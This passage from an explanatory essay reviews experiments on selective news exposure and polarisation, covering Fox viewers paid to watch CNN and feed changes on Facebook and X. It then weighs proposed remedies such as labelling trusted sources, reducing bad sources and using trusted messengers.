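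Two months after the payments ended, most of the group had gone back to watching Fox, and their opinions had largely returned to what they were before. Kalla told Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive. If the return to old opinions was real, it is hard to explain as careful reasoning. Fox continued to warn of fraud in voting by mail, and a viewer might reasonably have given those warnings some weight. But a channel's silence about infection rates in other countries shouldn't undo what a viewer has learned about them, especially if she now suspects that the channel leaves such things out. She may have forgotten what she learned, or neglected what the silence implies, as people do in the model by Bowen and colleagues.

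The viewers' return to Fox fits habit or enjoyment better than a search for accuracy. On average, they had just become more doubtful that Fox would report Trump's mistakes. With an election weeks away, a viewer who wanted an accurate picture had good reason to keep watching some CNN.

### Seeing less of one's own side

A platform can show people fewer views they agree with instead of adding opposing ones. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) did this for three months around the 2020 American election in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, but the lead academics had the final say on the analysis. The researchers took a random group from 23,377 users who had agreed to take part, and moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in that group's feeds. These posts made up 36 per cent of what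 the group saw, compared with 54 per cent for the other participants.

Removing a third of the like-minded posts people saw on Facebook during an election had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including how extreme their views were, how they felt about the parties and whether they believed false claims. The results didn't vary significantly with people's ideology or political knowledge. If like-minded posts on Facebook were a major cause of polarisation, removing that many should have had some effect.

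But this didn't show people much more of the other side. Posts from neutral sources took up more of the freed space than posts from opposing ones did. Political content also made up only about 7 per cent of what the typical American user saw on Facebook. If the cut fell evenly on all kinds of posts, the political posts it removed from like-minded sources had made up only about one in 80 posts in the feed.

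The experiment is also compatible with the small effects that others have found. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but the backfire among Republicans on Twitter was about 0.11, and being offered opposing outlets on Facebook changed feelings by about 0.03.

Participants also became more likely to engage with each like-minded post they still saw, although their total engagement with such posts fell. A feed can therefore show people less material they agree with without making them less interested in it. This result could reflect a preference for agreement or misplaced trust in like-minded sources.

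Other experiments changed the tone of what people saw. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts expressing hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers moved these posts up or down people's feeds without deleting any. Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, reports that people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw more felt about 2 degrees cooler.

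That is a larger change in feeling than Ro'ee Levy found after two months of opposing news, though Levy measured the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. The result makes it more plausible that anger caused the Twitter backfire, since tone can change how people feel about opponents. It doesn't prove this, because Bail and colleagues measured opinions on policy rather than feelings about opponents.

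Changing a feed can change opinions. In the 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, seven weeks on the platform's algorithmic feed moved people's opinions to the right. Nyhan and colleagues' result therefore applies to one change to the feed on one platform, and doesn't show that feeds are harmless.

All these experiments took place in the United States, and half ran during a presidential campaign, when many people had already made up their minds. They don't show what happens to someone who grows up hearing both sides.

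### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Those who see selective exposure as a bias usually want people to hear more of the other side, and the experiments give this some support. Opposing news made Fox viewers better informed and Facebook users slightly less hostile. The one sign of harm came from a feed dominated by political figures and campaigners. There are also two theoretical reasons for caution. Martinez and Tenev argue that a wider range of views can slow learning, and Hu and colleagues argue that compulsory balance can lead people to read less on their own. In the CNN experiment, which comes closest to testing Martinez and Tenev's claim, viewers learned more.

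A varied news diet seems to have an effect only while it lasts. Paying one Fox viewer $15 an hour to watch CNN for 5.8 hours a week would cost about $4,500 a year. A platform could provide variety far more cheaply. Ro'ee Levy found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets, even when they had subscribed to those outlets. Levy calculates that if people saw equal amounts of news from each side on Facebook, the gap in their feelings towards the parties would shrink by 3.76 degrees, almost as much as it had grown in 20 years. But this assumes that the effect of a small change in people's feeds can be scaled up many times over, and Levy warns against relying on it. The experiments also didn't test compulsory variety, since everyone who took part had agreed to, and a third or more of those invited on Twitter declined.

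If people avoid the other side because they can't tell good sources from bad, labelling the good ones is a natural remedy. Martinez and Tenev suggest marking the social media accounts of reporters from trusted news organisations. The laboratory evidence is encouraging. Participants readily chose the opposing expert when they knew it was more accurate, and students accepted unflattering test results when they knew how accurate the results were. But none of the field experiments tested a label. Martinez and Tenev also don't say who would decide which organisations are trusted, and readers may distrust whoever does.

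**Fewer bad sources** would help everyone in Martinez and Tenev's model, including people who still listen mostly to their own side. In the voter's example, if the share of accurate outlets rose from half to nine in ten, a report 3,000 jobs from her estimate would have a 52 per cent chance of coming from an accurate outlet, instead of 11 per cent. A report 4,000 jobs away would still have only a 9 per cent chance. She would listen to a wider range of reports but still distrust the most surprising ones.

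The field evidence is limited. Nyhan and colleagues' change to Facebook feeds reduced posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation, and people's belief in false claims stayed the same. But the change wasn't designed for that purpose, and it didn't change what people saw on television or other websites. Removing a large share of bad sources might have a larger effect, but people would first have to agree on which sources are bad.

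Both rational accounts imply that people with more time should choose more varied sources, and laboratory experiments on time pressure and reading limits support this. Outside the laboratory, however, the people with the most time for news are often the most one-sided. Broockman and Kalla paid people for their viewing time, but only for watching CNN. A fairer test would pay people for an extra hour of news a week and let them choose the outlet. If they spent the hour on the channel they already watched, lack of time was not why they had stayed with it.

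If people's trust is already distorted, the same news may do more good when it comes from someone they already believe. O'Connor and Weatherall proposed something similar for scientists who have stopped listening to one another. Chiang and Knight's study is consistent with this, since newspaper endorsements swayed readers more when they went against the paper's usual slant. Bail and colleagues likewise suggest that messages from ordinary people, or contact in person, might work better than tweets from politicians. Martinez and Tenev point out that someone trying to persuade people whose views are far from her own may do better by offering a compromise than by stating her view accurately. If the truth is 4,000 jobs away from what the voter thinks, telling the voter it is 2,000 away may change her mind more, but the claim is still false.

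None of the experiments described here compared the same news from a trusted and a distrusted source. Using material from the CNN study, researchers could show one group of Fox viewers a report on infection rates in other countries under Fox's name, show another group the same report under CNN's name, and test both groups two months later.
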